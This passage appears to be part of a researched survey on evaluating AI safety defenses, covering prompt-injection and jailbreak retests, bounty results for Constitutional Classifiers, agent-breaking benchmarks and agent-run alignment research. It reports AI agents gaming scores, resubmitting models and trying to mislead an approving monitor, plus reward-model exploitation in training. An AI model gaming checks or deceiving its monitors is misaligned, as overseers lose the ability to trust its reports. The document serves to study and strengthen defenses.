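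PIGuard held up best of the filters, but with it in place Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Some defenses partly protected GPT-5 Mini, and Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would have closed this gap, but they didn't test it.

### People against the automated search

Nasr and colleagues draw four lessons. Small fixed test sets mislead. Automated attacks can break a defense, but surviving them doesn't show that it is sound. Human attackers are still useful, and LLM judges are unreliable. The team learned the last lesson from their own attacker, which scored well against StruQ by exploiting a known quirk of language models without really beating the defense, so they checked the successful attacks by hand.

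The lesson about human attackers comes from 29 AgentDojo scenarios, each pairing a model with a defense, that both the competitors and the search attacker tried. At least one person succeeded on every scenario, though sometimes hundreds tried. The search, with a single run at each, succeeded on 69%. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%, only a little ahead of the search, and the other two who attempted all 29 did worse than the search. The results therefore support opening a defense to a crowd, but are weaker evidence about hiring any one tester.

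Some of the competition's detailed results are hard to reconcile with success on every scenario. Against the Protect AI filter, the success rate of submissions rounds to 0.0% for both versions of GPT-5. The two results are compatible only if a few submissions succeeded among thousands.

### Whether the attackers' budget decided the result

Nasr and colleagues set no limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. They compare machine-learning defenses with ciphers, which are secure because breaking them would take more computing power than anyone has. By that standard, a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can defeat in a day offers no real security.

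The paper's figures suggest that the generous budget mattered little. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, a successful search needed a median of 13 queries with no defense, 14 with Spotlighting, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out failed searches and the cost of running the language model that wrote the attacks, but someone with modest means could still have broken most of these defenses.

A more questionable assumption is that the attacker can see how the defense responds. The search attacker received each filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt, but someone who plants text in a stranger's inbox usually sees neither. They could still practise on their own copy of a filter if they can buy it or download it for free.

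Leaving out the effort an attack takes hides differences between defenses. In one MELON challenge, 11.1% of people's submissions succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, and 0.4% succeeded with MELON in place, so people needed roughly 28 times as many tries. In the PromptGuard challenge, submissions succeeded more often with the filter than without it on five of the six models. Nasr and colleagues correctly call both defenses broken, but only MELON made attacks much harder.

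MELON's advantage was also fragile. On GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, submitted attacks succeeded slightly more often with MELON than without it. The competition's organizers hadn't told participants which defenses they might face, and knowing the defense makes a large difference. On the open model Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defense worked and 95% of the time with that information.

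### Pricing an attack in computing operations

A defender might reply that any defense can be broken and what matters is how long it takes, which Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975 as the work factor. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) try to measure it for language models. They argue that because perfect robustness is out of reach, defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers.

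Their unit is the floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens of text takes about

operations ≈ 2 · N · L

so a 7-billion-parameter model handling 300 tokens needs about 4.2 trillion. The attacker's bill adds up the target model's work, any gradient calculations, any second model that writes the attacks, and the judge that scores them. Ehghaghi and colleagues then plot the share of harmful requests an attack has achieved against the operations spent, and read off the cost of reaching 50%.

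The tests covered three attacks on small open models, with at most ten steps per request. Between the half-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the compute needed to reach 50% success rose twentyfold with the gradient attack GCG. With ready-made jailbreak templates it rose less than threefold, and the templates still succeeded on 94% of requests to the larger model. Counting queries alone would have hidden this contrast. But the twentyfold rise partly reflects model size, because the larger model has 14 times as many parameters and each step of GCG therefore takes about 14 times as much compute, whether or not the model resists any better.

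The absolute figures are also doubtful. By the formula, one verdict from their 8-billion-parameter judge takes about 32 trillion operations, yet they report that templates reached 50% on the smallest model using 8.2 trillion operations in total. Their comparisons between models are probably more reliable than the totals.

The more useful finding is that costs vary widely within one model. In a version of Qwen3 with extra safety training, reaching 50% success cost about five times as much for harassment requests as for cybercrime requests. The extra training also made the model more vulnerable to GCG, which reached 50% on the safety-trained version but never on the ordinary one. A developer who published only an average cost would overstate the cost of the cheapest kind of harm and the cheapest attack.

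Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that none of their attacks adapted to a defense. A cost figure then has the same weakness as a static success rate, but in the other direction. If A is every attack the threat model allows and S is the list the evaluator tried,

lowest cost over S ≥ lowest cost over A

and the measured cost is a ceiling on what a good attacker would have to pay. It proves that breaking the system costs no more than this. It can't prove that breaking it costs at least this much, which is what a defender wants to know.

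### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed cost figures for a safeguard of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters placed around a model. One reads the user's input, and the other reads the model's answer as it appears and can cut it off midway. Anthropic's researchers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Language models turn the list into a large set of training examples, translate and disguise many of them, and add simulated jailbreaks.

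The safety claim covers only universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues focus on these because a non-expert trying to build a chemical weapon, for example, would need reliable help with many separate steps.

Anthropic invited 405 people to a bounty programme to test a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. They knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The best participant got answers to six questions under a stricter standard, which required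 detail similar to the unrestricted model's.

Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who named prompt injection, was disappointed that only a single jailbreak covering every question counted, since one that worked on some of them would also show a worrying gap. The results partly support him. At the half-detail standard, four reports contained a passing answer to even the most resistant question and more than 30 contained one to the easiest, so people who pooled their findings would have had partial answers to all ten. Sharma and colleagues reply that many of these answers earned points by being long or by responding to a harmless rewording of the question, and so would have helped a criminal much less than the scores suggest.

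They also estimate how much partial success helps an attacker. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But this assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker gets only one try at each, when an attacker who fails at one step can try again.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. In a static, automated test, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The human attackers had tested the prototype, not the version with the low refusal rate.

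Anthropic then opened an eight-level demonstration to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. According to an unofficial summary, Learn Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, the system held for five days, then four of 339 participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

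### How much a bounty result can prove

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four generations of the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The later generations judge each answer together with the request that produced it. The newest first checks the model's internal states with a probe that needs very little compute, and sends only suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. In the table, a high-risk jailbreak answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model, and a universal one answered all eight.

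| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme | 0.036% |
| Probe and filter | 198,000 | 1 | None in about 1,700 hours | 0.050% |

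The gain in convenience is large and well measured. The newest system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic and adds 3.5% as much computing as the oldest one did.

The gain in robustness is less certain because there were so few successful attacks, though the newest system may well be stronger. At the oldest system's rate of high-risk finds, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average. If finds come at random, the chance of seeing one or none is about 12%. For universal jailbreaks, the chance of seeing none is about 32%. The four systems also guarded different Claude models, and the bounty rules and questions changed over time.

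Going 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak still allows a fairly high failure rate. The usual statistical bound is one about every 580 hours, which is less than four weeks' work for a team of four, assuming attackers no better than those in the programme. That assumption matters because, although nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

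The averages in the table also leave out everyone who failed. The 27 hours for the oldest system is the average among participants who found a universal jailbreak, and it excludes the time others spent without finding one. The expected time for someone deciding whether to try is therefore longer.

### Hours to defeat deployed safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before and after release, measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. That time rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute could still bypass every system it tested. These figures come from its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which covers two years of testing (UK government,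 *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025).

Xander Davies (2025) broke the figure down in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk he gave for the institute that December. The time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months. Getting answers about biological misuse took about five hours, while getting other harmful content took about ten minutes. The time also varied by company, from around 30 minutes for some providers' latest models to five hours for others. Davies credits the improvement to deliberate work by the companies, since a model's general ability explained less than a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted.

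These are hours of expert work, which makes them more meaningful than a count of computing operations but harder to apply to other attackers. An amateur might need weeks to do what an AISI tester does in seven hours, or might copy the result. Finding a jailbreak takes a lot of work, but once someone publishes it, others can use it with almost no effort until the company blocks it. A company that has released its model's weights can't block it.

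An estimate of the effort needed to break a model's safeguards can become too low or too high over time. New safeguards raise the effort required, as the 40-fold increase shows, and a published attack can suddenly reduce it to almost nothing. If AI agents learn to do what the testers do, an hour of expert work will also become cheaper. A claim such as "seven hours for a universal biological jailbreak" is useful only with a date, a model version and a description of the testers.

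### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Even strong models are much more vulnerable when an attacker can retry. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance, a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time, so some goals must be much better protected than others. But 63% is far too high for a system that can move money.

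Some researchers therefore assume that attackers will fool the model, and put a layer of ordinary software around it that decides which actions it may take. The software doesn't judge whether text is malicious, so attackers have no such judgment to mislead. Narisetty and colleagues compare this with how programmers stopped SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of each command before inserting anything a user had typed, not by improving detection.

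The best-known design is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, published in 2025. CaMeL plans the task from the user's request alone, before it reads any untrusted data. A small interpreter carries out the plan, labels each piece of data with its source and who may see it, and checks those labels before every action. If a user asks it to summarize a web page and send the summary to a colleague, text hidden on the page can corrupt the summary, but it can't add a bank transfer to the plan.

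According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. It used nearly three times as much text as the undefended system. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their retest because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, where nothing in the data could change the plan. They add that such defenses suit only some tasks. For example, an assistant told to read an email and add any meeting to the calendar has to let untrusted text decide what it does.

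CaMeL's designers don't claim it stops an injection that merely makes a summary false. They also demonstrated two side channels in the system that can leak private data through something other than the actions the interpreter checks, such as whether a program stops with an error.

This claim is much more precise than "the model will refuse", and outsiders can test it more easily, though few have tried so far. Narisetty and colleagues warn that these defenses owe their reputation mostly to static benchmarks, as the twelve did before Nasr and colleagues retested them.

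They ran an adaptive test of one such defense in June 2026. Progent checks each action against a list of rules, and a language model writes and updates the rules. Its designers had reported cutting attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and had kept it at 4.2% or less under adaptive attacks of their own. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the experiment three times with a weak open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a subset of AgentDojo:

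| Office tools | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace messaging) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email and calendar | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack targeted the one part of Progent that could be fooled, the model that updates the rules. On average it did worse than the standard attack, which is a familiar warning sign because an attacker can always fall back on the standard one. Taking the stronger attack for each set of tools gives an average success rate of about 4.8%. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the wording meant to make the attack look safe to the rule-updating model also made the main model less likely to obey it.

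Progent appears to give real protection here, since even 4.8% is less than a fifth of the undefended rate. But with Progent, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. The email and calendar tools don't help the comparison, because no injection succeeded against the weak model there even without a defense.

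The study has not been peer reviewed, and its researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds agent-security tools on the same principle. They describe the result as "consistent with" the idea that rule-based defenses are harder to beat, but not as establishing it. They have not yet run the attack they consider the real threat, which reaches its goal using only actions the rules already allow.

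## AI agents as attackers and as authors of safety claims, 2025 to 2026

In the twelve-defense study, a language model wrote many of the attacks, but people chose the kind of attack for each defense. An AI agent here is a language model that can run programs, read the results and keep working for hours without help. If agents could make that choice too, almost any designer could run an adaptive test. Agents have also begun to design safety measures and report how well those measures work, so someone has to judge the agents' claims as well.

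### Seventy-five defenses for an agent to break

In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues measured how well agents could break defenses for image classifiers. They started from 612,495 papers, nearly everything posted to a large preprint server in ten years. Automatic filters reduced these to 1,652 that seemed to describe a defense, and the researchers picked out by hand 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another. Most of that code did not run after a few hours' work, often because it needed outdated software. The researchers got defenses from 46 papers running, for a total of 51 implementations, since some papers had several. They added 24 defenses that Carlini and Alexey Kurakin had rewritten as short, clean exercises for a self-study course.

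For each defense, the agent gets the code, a working version of the defended classifier, 1,000 pictures and a limit on pixel changes. It must return altered copies of the pictures that stay within the limit. A program can count how many of the altered pictures the classifier still labels correctly, so scoring needs no LLM judge. Carlini and colleagues prefer to report that accuracy for every defense. When they need a single number, they count a defense as broken if its accuracy falls below half its accuracy on untouched pictures.

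Even a perfect attacker might not score 100% by this rule. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network keeps just over half its accuracy under AutoAttack, so it would narrowly count as unbroken. The benchmark deliberately includes only a few defenses based on adversarial training.

| Model | Exercises broken | Researchers' own code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 24 (75%) | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 24 (54%) | 11 of 51 (21%) |

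The two figures usually quoted, 75% and 21%, come from different models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on the exercises than on real code, and the gap was about half as wide for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 13% is also uncertain, because the paper gives the count as six of 51 (12%) in one place and nine of 51 (18%) in another.

Carlini and colleagues split the task into four steps, which shows where Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck. It got 31 of the 51 real defenses running in a standard form and could compute gradients through 22 of them. The one-step attack worked on 13 and PGD on 11. Of its 40 failures, 29 came before it could try the one-step attack. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that version lacks.

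Better programmers would avoid most of these early failures, but the later ones are more relevant to adaptive evaluation. When a defense's gradients pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found the right fix, although Athalye and colleagues had published remedies in 2018. Including the published attack on a defense in the agent's instructions did not significantly raise its success rate.

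These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents could do by late 2026. The price was already low, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, so even an agent that fails four times out of five is worth running. Carlini and colleagues add that a success on their benchmark does not definitively break the original defense, because their versions of some defenses may be simplified or badly tuned.

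*Claudini* (2026) reports that newer AI agents improved on existing algorithms for attacking language models, mostly by recombining parts of earlier methods. The agents did much worse without a library of those human-written methods. *Claudini* argues that a claim about a defense is credible only if the defense at least survives attacks by such agents. That is a reasonable minimum, but a defense that survives may still have a weakness that no recombination of old methods would find.

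### An agent-made safety result

Other researchers have used agents to make models safer. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported that agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce political bias, one type of jailbreak, and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong).

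In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving warn that alignment research done by AI agents could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. An undetected error is worse than a failed search for a fix, because it leaves researchers confident that they have solved the problem. Human researchers made the same kind of mistake with defensive distillation and many later defenses.

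Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried to reduce this risk by choosing problems that public benchmarks already measure, so that they could use test scores to judge whether a fix worked. Anthropic released their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in August 2026. An apparent revision has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

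The study covered ten kinds of failure, one at a time. For each, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open-weight model. An agent read the literature, chose a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before it had any results. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, a separate program scored it, and all five agents could see the score. Altogether the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

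The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

On one test of hallucination (making claims that a source does not support), the untrained model scored 0.577, so raising its score to 0.75 would close 41% of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, which lowers the overall score when progress is uneven. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives an overall score of 40%, and failing to improve on any one benchmark gives zero.

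The table shows the best score for seven of the ten failures and the hidden benchmark that the agents did not get to optimize.

| Failure | Gap closed on visible benchmarks | Hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the user's goal) | 96% | Choices in text-adventure games |
| Deception | 82% | A new set of incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | 79% | Injections into a model that uses tools |
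| Jailbreaks | 67% | Another jailbreak benchmark |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Another part of a visible benchmark |
| Power seeking | 41% | Other games from a visible benchmark |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Another sycophancy benchmark |

The best-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues also report that the improvements held on models up to 4.7 times larger. In their results, the agents beat 28 safety researchers who had each spent up to eight hours on an idea. They don't treat this as a direct comparison, because each person's idea got one try and the agents took the best of roughly 150 tries.

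### What the agents could see

The agents knew which visible benchmarks they had to improve on, how the untrained model scored on each, and roughly what would help. After each attempt, they learned the new scores. They never saw the test questions, and the hidden benchmark's data sat under a separate user account that they couldn't read. But many of these benchmarks are public and the agents could search the web, so keeping benchmark data out of the training data also depended on the monitor.

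Chen and colleagues chose each hidden benchmark to test the same mechanism as the visible ones, so the hidden benchmarks are less independent than "hidden" suggests. For example, the hidden test for deception covers only lying under pressure, because a model that lies under pressure may need a different fix from one that lies because someone told it to. Success on the hidden benchmarks shows that a fix doesn't depend on particular test questions, but a user who reads that a method reduces deception would probably expect it to reduce other kinds of lying too.

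Taking the best of about 150 attempts also inflates the score, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If all 150 methods were equally good and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of three points, the best score would be about eight points too high.

Their most useful check gave each team of agents only one benchmark to work on. One team closed 70.9% of the gap on a prompt-injection benchmark, but its method closed only 2.0% on one of the two other visible benchmarks and −11.9% on the other, where it made the model worse. Three more teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark, and all three improved results on their own benchmark a good deal. On the benchmarks they hadn't worked on, the average change was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

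Any of these teams could have published an accurate score and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Chen and colleagues recommend using as many benchmarks as possible, and say it is hard to predict how well a fix will carry over. Benchmarks don't remove the fallible human judgment that worries Bowkis and colleagues, because people still have to choose the benchmarks, and a poor choice can hide an error just as well.

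### Testing the fixes in conversation

Chen and colleagues also tested the models with Petri, an open-source auditing tool that had not been used to choose the winning methods. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user, inventing situations meant to provoke bad behaviour, and also scored the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every kind of failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

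The size of the improvement varied a lot. In three-turn conversations, the best fix for prompt injection lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1. Since 1 is the best possible score, that closes about 86% of the gap:

(8.7 − 2.1) / (8.7 − 1) ≈ 86%

The best fix for deception closed 82% of the gap on the visible benchmarks but only 28% in the audit, where it lowered the score from 7.5 to about 5.7. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did about as well in the audit as the winner. Chen and colleagues suggest that the visible benchmarks may stop being informative beyond a certain point, or that such small models may have little room left to improve, but they leave the question open.

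### Whether anyone attacked the fixes

None of these tests is an adaptive attack on a fix. Petri's auditor is instructed to provoke a specific behaviour in a new scenario it invents, but the paper does not describe giving it the details of the fix. Some of the visible jailbreak tests reuse prompts saved from earlier attacks, so they are static in the strictest sense. Chen and colleagues report no attack designed against a particular fix.

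For most of the ten failures, this is a mild criticism. Someone who wants an accurate summary isn't trying to make the model hallucinate, so it matters more whether the tests resemble ordinary use. Jailbreaks and prompt injection are different because they always involve an attacker. The 67% and 79% measure how much better the models resisted attacks that weren't changed after the fix. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defenses they retested, many of which had looked nearly perfect in such tests.

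An attacker who has the model's weights might not need a new attack. Most of the jailbreak fixes combined more safety training with changes to the model's refusal direction, the same part of its internal states that attackers delete in abliteration. Chen and colleagues did not claim that their fixes would withstand abliteration, and they trained small open-weight models, whose users can change the weights.

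A tester who wanted to attack the fixes would have a good start, because each method comes with a written description that the monitor checked against the code, and Chen and colleagues released their code and benchmarks. Evaluators who follow Kerckhoffs's principle assume that an attacker has this kind of knowledge. Running five agents for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost up to $960, not counting the graphics processors. Anthropic could have spent a similar amount on agents that tried to break the winning jailbreak fix.

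### Side effects and cheating

A model can look safer by refusing more or by becoming less capable. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected a method if the resulting model scored clearly below the untrained model on general knowledge, grade-school mathematics or instruction-following. Their samples were small, so a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points usually passed. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and the fix for reward hacking lowered the mathematics score by 10 points.

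The claim about side effects became stronger as it reached a wider audience. The revised paper says the methods "largely" preserve general capability, and its appendix says the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged. The version with the original title omits "largely". Anthropic's public summary says Claude found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities". The summary does not mention that every fix lowered the measured score for following instructions.

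In larger experiments, the search strongly favoured methods that made the model refuse more. Twelve agents spent a week trying to fix ten failures at once in GLM-4-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters. The best method that passed all the checks scored 21.61. A researcher who measured only safety would have reported a rejected method that scored 48.02, but that method refused harmless requests more often than the original model did. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 failed the check on refusing harmless requests.

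The agents sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues had another monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In the rest, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the monitor that approved methods. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

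The 2.4% is a minimum because it counts only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic says that Claude's cheating still tends to show in its written reasoning and is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, but adds that this may not be true of future models. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A monitor that catches careless cheating has passed a static test, and might do worse against an agent that knew how it worked.

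In their final experiment, Chen and colleagues had a weaker model improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. After 60 hours, the early version had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But this comparison relied on Petri scores, which Sonnet 5 had spent those 60 hours optimizing, whereas the small models in the earlier experiments were tested on hidden benchmarks and an audit that played no part in choosing the fix. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not check whether any of their improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

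## Whether broken defenses teach better judgment of other safety claims

Researchers who spend years breaking defenses pick up habits that might help them judge other safety claims, such as that a model is honest or that an AI agent has found a fix for deception. They ask how much the testers knew about a defense when they chose their attacks. They distrust scores that look too good, and would probably have caught Sabre's impossible figures on a first reading. They try to break their own results before publishing them. When a defense is still unbroken, they ask who has tried to break it.

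That last question matters because a defense that hasn't been broken yet may still be unsafe. In the FAR.AI essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave (2023) sorts defenses into those that attackers have broken and those that "have not yet attracted concerted effort". This is a little unfair to Mądry's adversarial training, which withstood considerable effort within its stated limits. But Gleave points out that visible changes too small to confuse a person still easily defeat the best defenses.

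In cryptography, an unbroken cipher earns more trust the longer it withstands attack. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken by 1999, largely because its keys were too short. AES, a cipher adopted in 2001, has not been proved secure, but cryptanalysts believe it is secure in practice because many capable attackers have tried to break it since then and failed. A language-model defense that three people tested for a week has earned much less trust, even if nobody has broken it.

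In *The Adversarial Mind*, a February 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Carlini described how he attacks a new defense for image classifiers. He goes through a long list of defenses he has already broken and looks for the pattern that the new one fits. If the gradients are zero because the softmax has saturated, as in defensive distillation, he stops it from saturating. He says he isn't developing new science when he does this. He also reads scores as an attacker would, so 70% accuracy under attack means to him that he has to try about four times, even though the score sounds fairly strong.

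Much of that list, such as repairing a softmax, is useless for judging whether a chatbot is honest. So the question is whether the habits carry over without the list.

### Carlini's warning to alignment researchers

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers at the Vienna Alignment Workshop on 21 July 2024, Carlini argued that the lessons from broken defenses carry over to other safety claims. He called himself one of the people in the room who knew least about alignment, and offered his own field as a cautionary tale.

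He began with the premise that it is fairly easy to make a model look aligned. GPT-4 refuses when asked how to end all human life, but it answers when the question is put in many other ways. Developers therefore have models that behave well in ordinary use, but they want models that behave well in the worst case. This is plainly right about deliberate misuse, but it is less obvious that everything people mean by "aligned" is a claim about the worst case.

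Carlini next argued that researchers had failed at an easier version of the problem, even though they could check their answers. Anyone who can train a network by gradient descent can attack it the same way, by changing the input instead of the weights. Carlini, who came from computer security, found this surprising, because no such method finds the bugs in an ordinary compiled program, and people have to look for them one by one. Yet designers of classifier defenses kept getting their evaluations wrong, and he showed the audience his one-character attack on Sabre as an example.

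Some people object that Carlini picks papers that are easy to attack, so he turned to the best work. He showed how the highest accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 had changed over time. The trend looked roughly linear when AutoAttack came out in 2020, and extending it would have given about 90% by 2024, but progress flattened out. Carlini acknowledged that the field might have set itself too hard a problem, since it gave attackers full access to the model and let them change any pixel.

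Carlini summed up the field's record as over nine thousand papers in ten years with very limited progress on one small problem. That count exaggerates the effort that went into defenses, since the filters used to build AutoAdvExBench found far fewer papers that seemed to describe one. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard also shows some progress up to 2021. But Carlini was comparing the field's progress with what people can do. Any five-year-old can tell a cat from guacamole, and by that standard the field was still far from a solution.

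Carlini then argued that alignment researchers face a harder problem, because they can't define success precisely or search for failures as efficiently. He advised them to choose problems that don't contain the adversarial-example problem. A safety plan that needs a model that never fails on any input also requires solving adversarial examples. CaMeL, which Carlini helped to design, follows this advice.

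The advice depends on how much of the plan needs worst-case reliability. A decade of slow progress in one field doesn't show that progress on every safety problem will be as slow, and Carlini didn't claim that it did.

### What an adversary's failure says about chance

Carlini's last premise extends the argument to people who aren't worried about attackers. He said that if an adversary can't cause a failure even by trying, randomness won't cause it either. Someone who fears that a model might deceive its users by chance can therefore learn something by hiring a person to try to make it do so.

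A perfect adversary could search every possible situation. If it found none in which the model fails, no such situation would exist, so the model could not fail by accident either.

Real adversaries have limited skill and time, so their failure says less. Suppose that an ordinary use of the model leads to a failure with probability p, and that each of the adversary's n attempts is k times as likely to do so. If all n attempts fail, the tester can be about 95% confident that

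p ≤ 3 / (n · k)

and the number of failures to expect in N ordinary uses is at most about

3N / (n · k)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adversary makes 10,000 attempts and people use the model 100 million times a day. If the adversary is a million times better than chance at finding failures, the bound is 0.03 failures a day, and Carlini's premise holds comfortably. If the adversary is no better than chance, the bound is 30,000 a day. The true figure might then be ten a day, or one failure in every ten million uses, and such an adversary would almost certainly have found none.

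The premise therefore depends on k, the adversary's advantage over chance. With image classifiers, k is enormous because small random noise rarely changes a label and a gradient attack nearly always does. Nobody has measured k for most failures of language models, and it could be below one. A tester who tries only known jailbreaks is using the inputs the developer is most likely to have fixed, so an ordinary user with an odd request might be more likely to cause a failure.

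The advantage also applies only to the kind of failure being tested. A team that spends a month trying to get weapon instructions out of a model learns little about whether the model will delete a user's files by mistake. And testers have to be able to reach the same situations as users. If they may send only one message, they can't rule out a failure that appears after two hundred.

Another difficulty with Carlini's example is that a model doesn't usually learn to deceive people by chance. Developers train it by searching, over a very large number of steps, for behavior that scores well, so the search favors deception if it scores well. This process is much closer to an attack than to random noise, even though nobody is trying to make the model deceive anyone.

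### An attack without a human attacker

Gleave's 2023 essay is about this case. Many developers train language models with the help of a second network, the reward model. People rate a sample of the main model's answers, the reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer then trains the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The standard objective is

maximize over θ: E[ R(M_θ(x)) ] − β · KL(M_θ ‖ M₀)

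M_θ(x) is the main model's answer to the prompt x, and R is the reward model's score. The KL term measures how far the trained model's answers have drifted from those of the starting model, M₀, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized.

Without the penalty, this has the same form as an attack on a classifier. The reward model is a trained network, and the optimization searches for inputs, here the main model's answers, that raise its output. The score is R = H + e, where H is how good a careful person would judge the answer to be and e is the reward model's error. Training raises the sum, regardless of which part goes up. If fixing a bug adds one point to H, and a confident account of a fix that doesn't work adds two points to e, training will favor the confident account. Gleave says that exploiting the overseer is in this sense part of the main model's training objective.

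He gives several reasons to think it happens in practice. Reward models still give high scores to gibberish, which is why developers need the penalty term. One trained system appeared to human raters to be grasping an object when it was not. He also points to adversarial training that taught classifiers gradient masking instead of robustness.

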